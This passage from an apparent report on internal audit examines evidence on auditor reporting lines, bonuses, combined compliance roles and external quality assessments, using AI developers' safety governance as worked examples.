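The recommendations complicate this. Auditors in a training ground were more favourable to the investment, as a sceptic would expect. But auditors also gave the committee more favourable recommendations than they gave management, even though the committee opposed the investment. Hoos and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps auditors reporting to a doubtful committee felt they should make management's case, while those reporting to keen managers felt free to add some caution.

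The 79 people were in four groups of only about 20 each, so a few unusual answers could have shifted the results. The auditors were also giving advice on an investment, and they might be stricter when giving assurance that a control works.

Giving the committee power over promotions may not solve the problem. In a 2013 experiment that Hoos and colleagues summarise, Rose, Rose and Norman varied how much control the board had over auditors' promotion into senior management. Auditors who expected to become senior managers were less objective, and giving the audit committee more power also reduced objectivity. An auditor who depends on directors for her next job may tell them what they want to hear.

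Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, ran a similar test with auditors in the United States and India. The cases were split evenly between trainee managers and career auditors, and they reported to either the audit committee chair or the chief financial officer. Chacko expected career auditors to be more cautious, especially if they reported to the committee chair. But trainees and career auditors rated fraud and control risks about the same, and the combination of career path and reporting line made no significant difference.

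### What lenders believe

Outsiders have clearer opinions about reporting lines than the experiments on auditors justify. Kevin James surveyed bank lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* (2003). They thought an in-house audit department that reported to senior management offered less protection against fraudulent accounts than one that reported solely to the audit committee.

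The survey measured the lenders' opinions, so it can't show whether those opinions were correct. It also compared two extremes and left out the dual line that most companies use. But it shows why a company might want to announce a committee line even if its auditors behave exactly as before. Lenders who trust the company more might offer it better terms.

### Comparisons between companies

Experiments can't show whether a reporting line prevents real fraud or false accounts, so researchers compare companies instead. These comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose their own reporting lines. Careful directors may choose to have internal auditors report to the audit committee and also hire honest executives, so the reporting line may not be the reason those companies have less fraud.

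Suppose the reporting line has no effect on scandals, and that 100 companies have careful directors and 100 have careless ones. Internal auditors report to the audit committee at 80 of the careful companies and 40 of the careless ones, and to management at the rest. Whatever the reporting line, 5% of the careful companies and 15% of the careless ones have a scandal. That makes 10 scandals at the 120 companies where auditors report to the committee (8.3%) and 10 at the 80 where they report to management (12.5%). A researcher who couldn't tell careful directors from careless ones would wrongly conclude that reporting to the committee cuts scandals by a third.

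Researchers try to correct for this by comparing companies with similar boards, sizes and external auditors. However, it is harder to measure how carefully board members read reports than how many of them are independent.

Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) asked the heads of internal audit at large American companies how much power the audit committee had over them compared with management. Where the committee had more power, internal audit spent more of its budget on checking internal controls. This suggests that the people in charge of internal audit influence what it examines, which fits the common complaint that executives prefer auditors to look for savings. Another possible explanation is that directors who were already worried about weak controls both took more power over internal audit and asked it to do more work on controls.

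The same survey also showed why the formal line is a poor measure, because 96% of respondents agreed that the internal auditor reports to the audit committee. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the line might describe only a "ceremonial structure". The researchers therefore used answers from 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies for the 2009 fiscal year to measure how much influence the committee and management each had over several aspects of internal audit. They also considered whether internal audit was a training ground and how much of its work was outsourced. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the internal audit team.

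They compared these measures with common indicators of the quality of a company's accounts, including abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash. If they are much larger than a company's sales and assets would predict, managers may have inflated the profit. Abbott and colleagues found that internal audit improved the accounts only when it was both competent and independent.

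A stronger reporting line does little if auditors can't recognise problems, because the share of misstatements the committee learns of is roughly the share auditors detect multiplied by the fraction of those they are willing to report. Suppose auditors can detect 60% of misstatements and are willing to report half of those, so the committee learns of 30%. If they become willing to report everything they detect, the committee learns of 60%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If they can detect only 10%, the same change in willingness raises the total from 5% to 10%.

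Still, the measures are indirect. A high hourly cost may reflect an expensive city as well as skill, and companies that can afford skilled internal auditors may also have better accountants. Abnormal accruals are a rough measure of dishonesty. Ege cites research that found little or no correlation between such measures and known cases of intentional misconduct.

To study misconduct directly, Ege combined confidential IIA survey data with records of misconduct by senior managers, including settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement cases over fraud or foreign bribery. The sample covered 617 American companies from 2000 to 2009, with one observation for each year a company answered the survey. Of these 1,398 company-years, 9.9% involved alleged misconduct.

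Each internal audit team received a score from zero to six. It earned one point each for above-average experience, professional certification, training and funding, another if the company did not use it as a training ground for managers, and another if it reported functionally to the audit committee. After adjusting for the board, external auditor and other factors, companies whose teams scored one standard deviation above average had a misconduct rate about 2.3 percentage points lower than those with average teams.

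When he separated competence from objectivity, only competence was linked to less misconduct. Of the six characteristics, only the share of certified auditors had a clear link of its own. After misconduct came to light, companies hired more experienced and better certified auditors but did not improve on his measure of objectivity. Ismael and Kamel later reported something similar for British companies, where competence did more than independence to limit accounting that inflates profits.

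Ege warns against concluding from his results that reporting lines don't matter. His measure of objectivity depended heavily on the formal line to the audit committee, and the share of his companies with that line rose from 51% in 2000 to 80% in 2002 and over 90% every year from 2004. The effect of a reporting line is hard to measure when nearly every company has one. However, he also found no link between objectivity and misconduct in 2000 and 2001, when only a little over half of the companies had the line. Those years provide a better test because the companies differed more, although they are only two years of data.

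In Ege's unadjusted data, audit teams scored lower on objectivity in the misconduct years, but the link disappeared once he adjusted for differences between companies, such as ownership and whether the founder was still chief executive. That is what one would expect if good reporting lines were mostly a sign of a well-run company.

Ege's result for competence could have the same weakness. A well-run company might hire certified auditors and also choose executives who don't pay bribes. To rule this out, he needed something that affected the quality of internal audit but had no other connection with misconduct. He tried the average quality of other internal audit teams in the same industry, and whether the company was on the New York Stock Exchange, which requires an internal audit function, but neither worked. His records also contain only discovered misconduct, and good auditors might lead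 to more being discovered.

On balance, the company data suggest that power over internal audit matters more than the formal reporting line. Abbott and colleagues asked who actually had influence over internal audit and found that independence mattered when auditors were also competent. Ege relied more on the formal reporting line and found no effect from independence.

### Bonuses for the head of internal audit

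The 2024 Standards leave the chief audit executive's pay largely to management, so it matters whether pay affects her work. FM magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) describes a survey of 1,600 North American internal auditors. About half of the chief audit executives and 39% of audit staff received bonuses based on profit or revenue.

Such a bonus can reward an auditor for staying silent even if no executive pressures her. If a serious finding would delay an AI developer's launch into the next financial year, the chief audit executive might lose money by reporting it. The survey's report says that these bonuses did not compromise auditors' objectivity, but that conclusion relies on the auditors' assessments of themselves, and an auditor whose bonus has affected her judgement is unlikely to know it.

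Chen, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?*, found that external auditors' fees were higher at companies that linked the chief audit executive's pay to company performance. External auditors can save time by relying on internal audit's work, but according to the Journal of Accountancy, American auditing standards first require them to decide that the internal auditors are competent and objective. External auditors who distrust a chief audit executive's bonus would be expected to rely less on her team and do more of the checking themselves, which would raise their fees.

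The finding suggests that external auditors see these bonuses as a risk. But they may be wrong about the chief audit executive, just as James's lending officers may have been wrong about reporting lines. Companies that pay large performance bonuses may have more aggressive managers or more complicated accounts, which would raise the fees anyway. Banning profit-based bonuses for every chief audit executive would go further than the European rules for banks, and would change the pay of a large part of the profession on evidence that is mostly about appearances.

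### Why experiments and company data can disagree

The two kinds of research measure different stages of the same process. In an experiment, the auditor is given the facts and only has to rate them, whereas in a company she must first find the problem, and then someone must act on her report. Reporting to the committee could make her rate a fraud risk slightly lower and still reduce fraud, because the directors would at least hear about it. It could also make her completely frank but prevent no fraud, if executives had kept the relevant records from her.

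"Reporting to the audit committee" also means different things in different settings. In an experiment, it may be only a sentence or two in a written case. In a company, it can range from a weekly phone call to half an hour each quarter with a chair who doesn't want to hear about problems. Norman and colleagues may be right about auditors who have never met their committee, and the IIA right about those who know the chair well.

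An auditor in an experiment also makes only one decision, while a real chief audit executive learns over several years whether the directors panic, whether they protect her, and whether the chief executive holds a grudge. If the committee handles her first serious finding well, she may be bolder in reporting the second.

### A study that would settle it

The ideal test would change reporting lines at real organisations that had not chosen the change. In 2013, NASDAQ proposed requiring every company listed on its exchange to have an internal audit function under the sole responsibility of the audit committee. Researchers could have run this test on companies that had to move their auditors, but NASDAQ shelved the proposal after companies raised concerns about the cost.

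The OCC could create a smaller test. If it raises the size threshold for its heightened standards as proposed, the audit committees of about 30 banks will no longer have to approve the chief auditor's pay. Researchers could compare those banks with the eight that must still follow the rule. But most of the 30 might keep their current arrangements, and serious audit failures are too rare for a comparison of so few banks to show much.

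A government with many agencies could run a better test. If Quebec adopted Roussy's proposal for its public bodies, it could phase in the change over several years and draw lots to decide which bodies go first. One group would keep its current reporting line to management for now. A second would gain a line to the audit committee, but management would still control auditors' pay and dismissal. A third would gain the same line, and the committee would control pay and dismissal. Comparing the second and third groups would test Ege's suggestion that a line to the committee is risky unless the committee can protect the auditor.

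The researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on a scandal. They could keep every draft report and count the serious findings that management persuaded the auditors to drop or soften before the committee saw them. Some of these changes would be honest corrections, which retired auditors could identify without knowing which group a report came from.

A study like this would have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors wrongly soften 20% of serious findings under the management line and 10% under one of the alternatives. Researchers would need about 200 serious findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. But the same audit team, under the same boss, produces all the findings from one public body, so ten findings from one body are less informative than ten from ten bodies. With ten findings per body and a correlation of 0.1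 between them, the number needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, to about 380. The study would then need 38 bodies in each group, or 114 across the three groups.

Stored drafts would still miss self-censorship, since an auditor who avoids a sensitive subject never writes a draft about it. To detect it, the researchers could plant harmless faults with the agencies' agreement, so that they knew what there was to find. For example, they could leave a test account open after its supposed owner has left, or split a dummy purchase to stay under an approval limit. If auditors in one group found fewer of the faults, they were either less skilled or not looking. If they found the faults but did not report them, the researchers could check whether the reporting line was the reason.

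## Can the chief audit executive also run compliance or risk management?

An auditor's independence also depends on what else she is responsible for. Suppose a chief audit executive also runs compliance, and her compliance staff design a course on handling customer data. A year later, her auditors find that most of the sales team still mishandles the data. If they report that the course was poor, they criticise their own boss, who has to approve the report. If they blame the sales managers, nobody can be sure they based that conclusion on the evidence.

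Auditors call this problem self-review, and it can affect even honest auditors. A person who has designed a control already believes it works, and she will probably test it for the failures she thought of when she designed it. A reporting line to the board offers little protection, because the bias comes from the auditor's own past decisions rather than from executive pressure.

### What Standard 7.1 requires

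The Standards allow a chief audit executive to hold other roles. If a role might impair independence, Standard 7.1 requires her to discuss it first with the board and senior management and advise them on safeguards. As an essential condition, the board must acknowledge the impairment when it approves the role. The IIA says a chief audit executive might take on such a role, for example, when a new regulation requires controls quickly, when she has the most suitable expertise, or when the organisation is too small to afford a separate compliance function.

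If the role is ongoing, the charter must describe the responsibilities, the nature of the work and the safeguards. If the area is subject to internal auditing, the organisation must also find another way to get assurance on it. The IIA's example is a competent outside provider that reports independently to the board, but other arrangements could also meet the requirement. A board could leave compliance out of internal audit's scope, in which case the rule on alternative assurance would not apply and possibly nobody would audit compliance.

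If the chief audit executive runs compliance or risk management temporarily, an independent third party must provide assurance on that area during that time and for 12 months afterwards. She must also draw up a plan to hand the duties back to management. If she ran compliance from March to August 2027, the third party would be needed until the end of August 2028. The IIA's advice on the standard describes the third party as overseeing the assurance work in those last 12 months, rather than doing it. It also treats the 12 months as open to discussion, since others may doubt her impartiality for longer.

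Standard 2.2 requires someone outside internal audit to oversee any assurance work on an area for which the chief audit executive is responsible. She therefore can't meet the requirement by giving the audit to a deputy.

### How many heads of audit hold other roles

Combined roles are normal in North America. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), 86% of heads of audit were responsible for at least one area outside internal audit. The table gives the shares responsible for some of the main areas. "Risk management" here means the organisation-wide programme for identifying and managing risks.

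| Sector | Risk management | Compliance | Fraud investigation | Sarbanes-Oxley programme | No other role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 24% | 20% | 22% | 15% | 26% |
| Listed companies | 47% | 30% | 48% | 80% | 7% |
| Private companies | 48% | 10% | 52% | 45% | 14% |
| Nonprofits | 35% | 26% | 59% | 6% | 9% |
| Public sector | 26% | 37% | 65% | 2% | 13% |
| All | 34% | 27% | 47% | 31% | 14% |

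Some of these roles are riskier than others. Investigating fraud is close to auditing, and it creates little self-review unless the investigator also designs the controls against fraud. Running compliance or risk management is riskier because the auditors are supposed to examine both. The risk of running the Sarbanes-Oxley programme depends on whether the chief audit executive only tests the accounting controls or also designs them.

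The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, found a lower figure in another of its surveys, a global one for *Collaboration Without Compromise*. Of the more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals who responded in late 2025, 32% said their head of internal audit had second-line duties, most often risk management, internal control or compliance. The figure for North America was 30%, compared with 86% in the other survey. The difference may come from the wording, since many people would not count a fraud investigation as second-line work.

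In the global survey, 80% of respondents said that no duties shared between the second and third lines threatened internal audit's independence at their organisation. The Foundation concludes that the risk is limited in practice. But many respondents were judging arrangements they work in, which is a kind of self-review.

### What research finds

Few studies have tested the effect of combined roles. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* (Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker, 2025) reviews 77 studies of internal audit and risk management published between 2004 and 2024. It sorts them using an IIA position paper that separates assurance, advice that needs safeguards, and management duties that auditors should not take on, such as deciding how to respond to a risk. Only 15 studies dealt with those management duties, and some of the 15 were about other threats, such as using internal audit to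 train managers. The review concludes that the limits of acceptable advice are still uncertain.

The Australian experiment in which a strong audit committee made no difference also tested the effect of self-review. The participants, 117 certified internal auditors, read about a serious breakdown in a construction company's risk procedures. In one version, the company's chief internal auditor had only evaluated the procedures. In the other, he had told the risk officer which ones to adopt and insisted on cheaper ones. Participants thought he was less likely to report the breakdown to the audit committee, rather than quietly fix it, if he had helped choose the procedures. The difference was about two points on a nine-point scale. They also doubted that the committee would discover the breakdown on its own.

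This result supports the worry about self-review, although the participants were guessing what a fictional colleague would do. The colleague had also made decisions that the IIA's guidance reserves for managers, so the result is weaker evidence about an auditor whose second role has clear limits.

External auditors seem less concerned about combining these roles. *Internal auditors' engagement in risk management* (Slapničar, 2020) describes an experiment in which 92 external auditors decided how far to rely on a company's internal auditors. They relied most on internal auditors who advised on risk management under a strong audit committee, less on those who gave only assurance, and least on those who gave advice under a weak committee. Slapničar suggests that external auditors value the understanding of risks that comes with advisory work.

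The internal auditors in this experiment advised on risk management but did not run it, so external auditors might have much less trust in a chief audit executive who does both jobs. The two experiments also gave different results on what a strong committee achieves. If both are right, a strong committee reassures outsiders more than it changes what the internal auditor reports.

### The case for and against combining roles

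The main argument for combining roles is that a small organisation might otherwise leave one of them unfilled. In the global survey, 42% of respondents who gave the size of their internal audit function put it at five people or fewer. An organisation with three auditors may be unable to afford a separate head of compliance, and it is probably better off with a compliance programme that the chief audit executive runs and an outsider checks every year than with none.

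A second role can also give the auditor better information. In the earlier example, the AI developer's chief executive would have found it hard to exclude the chief audit executive from launch meetings if the auditor had also run compliance and had to confirm before each launch that the company was following the law.

Supporters also point to the benefits of cooperation. In the global survey, 90% of respondents reported some benefit from coordination between the second and third lines, most often better risk coverage or less duplicated work. But two teams with separate leaders can share a list of risks and plan their work together, so these answers don't show that one person should lead both.

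The first argument against combining the roles is that the company loses a second opinion. Suppose a company breaks its rules 100 times in a year and compliance staff catch 80 of the breaches. Auditors who take a different approach might catch half of the remaining 20. If the same person leads both teams and they use the same checklist, the auditors may miss all 20.

A combined role also gives management more power over the auditor. As head of compliance, she is an ordinary executive, and the chief executive can set her targets and criticise her for slowing down a product. He is not supposed to do either to her as head of internal audit, but she can't easily set aside his opinion of her when she turns to audit work.

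Bank supervisors take the stricter view that auditors should not design or operate the controls they audit. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit* cites a British parliamentary commission that concluded in 2013 that the three lines had failed at banks partly because the boundaries between them were blurred. It also blamed the dominance of staff paid to bring in revenue, so separating audit from compliance would have fixed only part of the problem.

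For a large organisation, the case against is stronger, because it can pay for two leaders and have their teams coordinate.

### How well the safeguards work

Disclosing the conflict in the charter is the weakest safeguard, because it informs the directors but doesn't make the auditor any less attached to her own work. The IIA's *Internal Audit and the Second Line of Defense* also asks the chief audit executive to confirm that management accepts the risk to her independence. This adds little protection, since managers who would prefer a weaker auditor have no reason to refuse.

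An outside provider is better, if the board chooses it and receives its report directly. If the chief audit executive hires the provider, decides what it will examine and approves its invoices, the provider has a commercial reason to go easy on her. The check may also be narrower than the board thinks, because an outsider who reviews compliance once a year won't see the audit of the sales team, in which the auditors had to decide whether the compliance course was at fault. The directors could ask to see every audit finding that may have been caused by the other department the chief audit executive runs.

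Time limits help only if someone is ready to take over. Respondents to the global survey complained about auditors who fill gaps between the lines, which can gradually become a management job. A board can reduce this risk by naming the successor and the handover date when it approves the role.

### The shortage of experts at AI developers

Large AI developers have enough money for two leaders, so their main reason to combine roles would be a shortage of people who understand both models and controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that the shortage affects only part of the work. They divide possible audits into three levels:

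- Audits of models, such as whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid, need scarce AI safety specialists.
- Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and the security of model weights, can mostly use ordinary IT audit skills.
- Audits of governance, such as who can override a decision to delay a release, need little special technical knowledge.

The finding about the 140 engineers belongs to the second level, because the auditors did not need to know how to test a model for cyberattack skills.

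For the first level, Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. This would let a developer hire an experienced auditor from another industry without having to turn its safety team into auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance on how they manage systemic risk, but they can decide who provides it.

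### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

A safety officer's duties, rather than the job title, show which of the three lines the job belongs to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. One member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for putting the policy into practice. The policy lists six duties for this officer, which fit the three lines roughly as follows.

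| Duty | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve decisions to develop or deploy models | First | The officer accepts a risk for the company |
| Oversee the policy's implementation and resources | First and second | The officer helps to run the controls |
| Propose changes to the policy | Second | The officer helps to write the rules |
| Check major contracts against the policy | Second | The officer checks other people's business decisions |
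| Receive and address reports of noncompliance | Second | A compliance officer often does this |
| Interpret the policy | Second | The officer tells staff what the rules mean |

None of this is third-line work. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to the company's risk reports, so an internal auditor in this post would have to give assurance on her own approvals. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in 2024. Because the post combines first- and second-line work, a separate third line is more valuable.

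The word "independent" can also be misleading. The Rundown AI carried a job advertisement for a risk manager to stress-test the plans for implementing the policy, and the advertisement mentioned a need for "independent assessment". The job is on the responsible scaling team, so it belongs to the second line, even if the risk manager is independent of the engineers who wrote a plan.

The policy includes checks on the officer's work. Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation, and about once a year it commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures. If an employee reports the officer for breaking the policy, the report must go to at least one director. Of these checks, the third-party review is closest to what Standard 7.1 requires for a combined role. However, it does not assess whether the results were safe, and the policy does not require the reviewer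 to report directly to the board.

An earlier review shows why it matters who checks a company's compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and its reasons may have been good, but it judged its own delay harmless and relaxed the rule it had missed. A reviewer from outside the company could have told the board whether those decisions were justified.

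### The head of safety evaluations moves to internal audit

Suppose the developer's chief audit executive leaves, and the board asks the head of safety evaluations to replace her from 1 March 2027. He knows which tests a model can pass too easily and which results his team tends to describe too favorably. An auditor from a bank might need years to learn this.

For the first year, he can hardly use that knowledge on the evaluations, where it would help most. Under Standard 2.2, his objectivity is presumed to be impaired if he gives assurance on them before March 2028. His staff can't do the work under his supervision either, because the IIA wants the people who supervise an audit to be independent of the activity too. The audit committee would need an outside provider that reports to the committee rather than to him. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major model release every 110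 days, so the provider would cover roughly three releases. Meanwhile, he could audit areas he never ran, such as payroll or office security.

The 12-month period may also end too early. If his successor still uses his tests in 2029, he would be judging his own design two years after he left. Under Standard 2.2, auditors must also not assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible, and that sentence has no time limit. The board could therefore keep him from auditing the evaluations until the company has replaced his main tests and withdrawn the models he cleared.

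If he kept both jobs, the outside provider would have to stay as long as he did. Internal audit would then never examine the evaluations, which may be the developer's most important control. The board would do better to leave him where he is, appoint an experienced auditor and pay for outside specialists to help her.

### The chief audit executive writes the safety framework

Suppose the developer has no safety framework, and a new law gives it four months to publish one. The chief audit executive knows what makes a rule testable, so the chief executive asks her to write it. This resembles the IIA's example of a new regulation that requires controls quickly, so she may accept if the board approves the role and its safeguards.

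The chief executive's defence to the later finding about the 140 engineers relies partly on the framework's failure to define "use". If the chief audit executive wrote the framework, she would have to decide whether her own poor drafting excuses the breach. She might rate the finding low to avoid the question, or high to show that her wording was clear. Either way, the directors would have reason to doubt her rating.

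Under Standard 7.1, a third party would have to provide assurance on the framework while the chief audit executive was writing it and for 12 months after she handed it over. The board should specify that this includes audits of whether staff follow the framework, because those audits may depend on how its wording is interpreted. The third party would then cover much of the company's safety work, and internal audit would have little to do with that work for more than a year.

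She could give most of the same help as an adviser. The head of policy would write the framework, and the chief executive would remain responsible for its content. She would read the drafts and point out, for instance, that nobody can test a ban on "use" unless the framework says whether a single query by one engineer counts. If the company ignored her advice, she could still audit the result. She would first have to confirm that advising had not impaired her objectivity, and she could assign the audit to staff who had not worked on the drafts.

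## Can an outside assessor confirm that internal audit is independent?

Each year the chief audit executive tells the board whether internal audit is independent, so she is judging her own position. The Standards therefore require an outsider to examine internal audit at least once every five years. In this external quality assessment, assessors can usually establish whether the formal protections exist, but they have a much harder time finding out whether an executive talked the auditors into softening a report.

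### How the assessment works

Standard 8.3 requires the chief audit executive to run a quality programme. Under Standard 12.1, she must monitor internal audit's work continuously and assess it periodically. She reports the results to the board and senior management at least once a year.

Standard 8.4 covers the external assessment. The IIA's *Quality Assurance and Improvement Program (QAIP)* says that the assessors must be qualified and independent, and that at least one must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor credential. The IIA does not certify people as assessors, according to its *Quality Services Frequently Asked Questions*, so the board has to judge their competence.

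The Standards set out the board's role in the assessment as essential conditions. The board approves the assessment plan and should require the assessors to send it the complete results directly, so that neither the chief audit executive nor the chief executive can leave out unflattering parts. If Dutch assessors hear that an audit committee has no interest in the report, they must check this with its chair and record it as a finding.

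The Standards also allow a self-assessment with independent validation, in which internal auditors rate themselves and an outsider checks their work. This is a weaker test of independence, because the auditors whose independence is being assessed gather the evidence first. The board should approve the reasons for choosing this method.

Assessors now use four ratings. In IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (2024), which Dutch assessors must use, full conformance means everything is in order. General conformance means there are gaps, but internal audit has achieved the standard's intent. Partial conformance and nonconformance both mean it has not achieved that intent, and they differ in how much work the remedy needs. The older scale had three ratings, the highest of which was general conformance. According to IIA-Australia's *Quality Pre-Assessment* (2026), internal audit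 must fully conform with all 52 standards to be rated in full conformance overall.

Combining these ratings can hide a problem with independence. The Dutch guide splits Standard 7.1, on organisational independence, into 21 requirements and marks seven as critical, including the direct reporting line to the board. The board's power to appoint and remove the chief audit executive and her private meetings with directors are not among the seven. Both could fall partly short, and the standard could still be rated as in general conformance.

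Under the Dutch scheme, an internal audit function that only partially conforms with Standard 7.1 as a whole still receives an overall rating of "general achievement" if it does well on everything else. Assessors may depart from the scheme if they explain why, but if they follow it, a company could truthfully announce a good overall rating after they had found that it did not achieve the intent of the independence standard.

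### Testing independence at the AI developer

Suppose assessors visit the AI developer a year after its auditors reported that 140 engineers had used an untested model. They might collect the following evidence on independence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and the minutes of its approval | The board gave internal audit a mandate and a direct line | Whether executives respect them |
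| Minutes or calendar entries for private sessions | The sessions took place | Whether the chief audit executive spoke frankly |
| Records of her appointment and pay | The board authorised the appointment and commented on her pay | Whether directors only signed what the chief executive proposed |
| Budgets and staff numbers over several years | A cut followed an unwelcome audit | Why management wanted the cut |
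| Dated drafts and final reports | A rating fell, or a report was late, after managers saw the draft | Whether the managers had corrected a mistake |
| Interviews and surveys | Disputes that nobody wrote down | What people were afraid to mention |

Most of the examples of evidence in the IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024) are documents, such as minutes, attendance records and board approvals. To show that auditors have the courage to report bad news, the tool suggests performance reviews that list honesty and courage as objectives, and feedback from the people the auditors deal with. IIA Netherlands acknowledges that auditors' behaviour is "often difficult to determine". Its assessors therefore look at the measures that encourage good behaviour and at how the chief audit executive handled any incidents, though they may never hear about incidents she didn't record.

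Drafts are probably the best evidence of pressure. Suppose they show that the rating of a finding about the security of model weights dropped from high to low two days after the research director read it. The assessors should ask what changed. If the audit file contains new test results, the auditors probably corrected an error. If it contains only an email asking for "more balance", the assessors have good reason to suspect interference. But if the director made the request by phone before anyone saved a draft, the file will show no sign of it.

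The assessors also read only some of the audit files. For 2026, IIA Netherlands' *Aantal te beoordelen opdrachten bij kwaliteitstoetsingen* (2025) requires them to examine at least one audit for every two staff in a medium-sized function. The developer has ten auditors, so the minimum is five of its 24 annual audits. If managers had improperly softened one report, assessors who chose five files at random would have a 21% chance of picking it. If managers had softened two, the chance of picking at least one would be 38%.

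The assessors must choose from a complete list of the past 12 months' audits, so the chief audit executive can't just give them her best files. But the assessments are five years apart, and the assessors may never look at most of the work done in between. IIA Netherlands defends this focus on the present because it thinks assessments are for learning and improvement. That is sensible for a chief audit executive who wants advice, but less useful to a director who wants to know whether the chief executive pressured the chief audit executive three years ago.

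An audit that never happened leaves no file, so assessors can look for gaps by comparing the company's main risks with the audits it carried out, much as the OCC did in the Wells Fargo case. They can also interview former internal auditors, who have less to lose. If the chief executive stopped inviting the chief audit executive to launch meetings, assessors would probably learn of it only from the chief audit executive or from old invitation lists.

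### How many functions pass

Many internal audit functions have not met the profession's rules on quality. IIA Netherlands' *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement* reports that 34% of chief audit executives in the IIA's 2015 global survey said they fully conformed with the requirement for a quality programme. *Looking to the Future* (2018) reports that almost half did not use all the Standards. These figures are old, and because they are self-reported, the true level of conformance may have been lower.

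Functions that do undergo an assessment usually pass. *Lessons Learned from External Quality Assessments 2019-2020* (Hartog, 2021) covers 44 Dutch assessments by eight organisations. Of the functions assessed, 41 (93%) generally conformed, three partially conformed and none failed. In 2018, three of 35 failed.

This apparent improvement may reflect a change in the rating scale. Until May 2019, Dutch assessors could give only an overall pass or fail, so some of the functions that later received a partial rating might have failed under the old system. The share that fell short hardly changed, going from 8.6% to 6.8%.

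Hartog reports that all 44 functions had a position in the organisation and contact with the board that safeguarded their independence. Twelve received recommendations, mainly about confirming independence each year and explaining threats to objectivity. The assessors were stricter about the standard on the scope of the functions' work. Thirteen functions only partially conformed with it, often because they did not report on how well risk management was working.

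Dutch companies may position their auditors well. But many chief audit executives in the 2015 survey reported pressure to change their findings, and assessors may miss such pressure when the audit function's position looks excellent on paper.

The IIA's own assessment service also passes most of its clients, according to the IIA's *Top 5 Challenges with Standards Conformance*, which used 2018 data. Early assessments under the new Standards have included some criticism of reporting lines. *External Quality Assessment Successful Practices and Enhancement Observations* (Kahl, 2025) lists moving the administrative reporting line to the chief executive as a possible improvement.

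None of these figures shows that an assessment makes internal audit better. The 2015 survey found that functions with fully developed quality programmes differed from others, but a generous budget could pay for both a quality programme and better auditors. Ege's study of misconduct doesn't test this, because his six measures of internal audit did not include whether the function had passed an assessment.

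It is also uncertain whether a favourable assessment would make external auditors more willing to rely on internal audit's work. Researchers could test this by giving external auditors the same case with and without a favourable assessment, much as Slapničar varied the strength of the audit committee.

### Objections to the assessors

The organisation under assessment chooses and pays its assessors, so a firm that wants another contract in five years has a reason to avoid a harsh report. It is little reassurance that the same problem exists in financial auditing, where companies also pay their external auditors.

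Dutch rules reduce the danger without changing who pays. According to IIA Netherlands (2024), the internal audit function picks from a list of assessors whose leaders have passed a check by a supervisory body. That body receives every full report within a month, whatever the result, and may inspect the assessors' files. If internal audit falls short, it must improve and be reassessed, and the chief audit executive could eventually lose their IIA membership.

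The rules on conflicts of interest are less strict. A firm that audited the company's accounts or advised it on internal control in the current or previous year may still do the assessment, as long as there are safeguards and the report describes them.

Organisations can save money by reviewing each other's internal audit functions, but two that swap reviews both have a reason to be lenient. IIA-Australia's *Selecting an External Quality Assessment (EQA) Assessor* (2025) rules out such swaps, although a rotation among three or more organisations may be acceptable. Three AI developers could set up a rotation in which none reviews its own reviewer. This would make a tacit agreement to be lenient harder to maintain. However, their heads of audit might well know each other, and each company would have to show its audit files to a competitor.

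High pass rates partly reflect preparation. IIA-Australia describes a "pre-assessment", in which an assessor points out gaps for internal audit to fix before the official assessment. It acknowledges that the audit committee doesn't usually see the pre-assessment report and that functions which prepare this way are more likely to get a higher rating.

Pre-assessment is useful if it leads to real improvements, such as better-trained auditors. It is less useful for independence, because the directors may never learn that there was a problem. Suppose the pre-assessor finds that the board never meets the chief audit executive privately. The executive then arranges two private sessions, and the official assessors see them in the minutes and report to the directors that everything is in order.

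### Peer review of inspectors general

US inspectors general undergo a similar check more often. Every three years, an outside reviewer must rate their audit offices pass, pass with deficiencies or fail, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *External Peer Reviews*. Federal law allows only another federal audit body to do the review, so an inspector general can't hire a sympathetic consultant. Separate reviews cover investigations and inspections.

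Much more of this system is public than of the IIA's. The inspectors' council, CIGIE, publishes the schedule, the reviewers' guide and their checklists through its *IG Peer Reviews* page. Individual offices also publish their results. For example, the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, posted a 2016 review of its investigations that named the Railroad Retirement Board as the reviewer (TVA OIG). An outsider who wants the full method behind an IIA rating has to buy the IIA's *Quality Assessment Manual, 2024 Edition* (2024), which costs non-members $350.

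Reviewers may still be reluctant to fail colleagues who could later review them. Follow-up has also been weak. According to a comment in CIGIE's *Audit Committee* questionnaire, the 2009 guide did not require reviewers to check what had happened to their recommendations.

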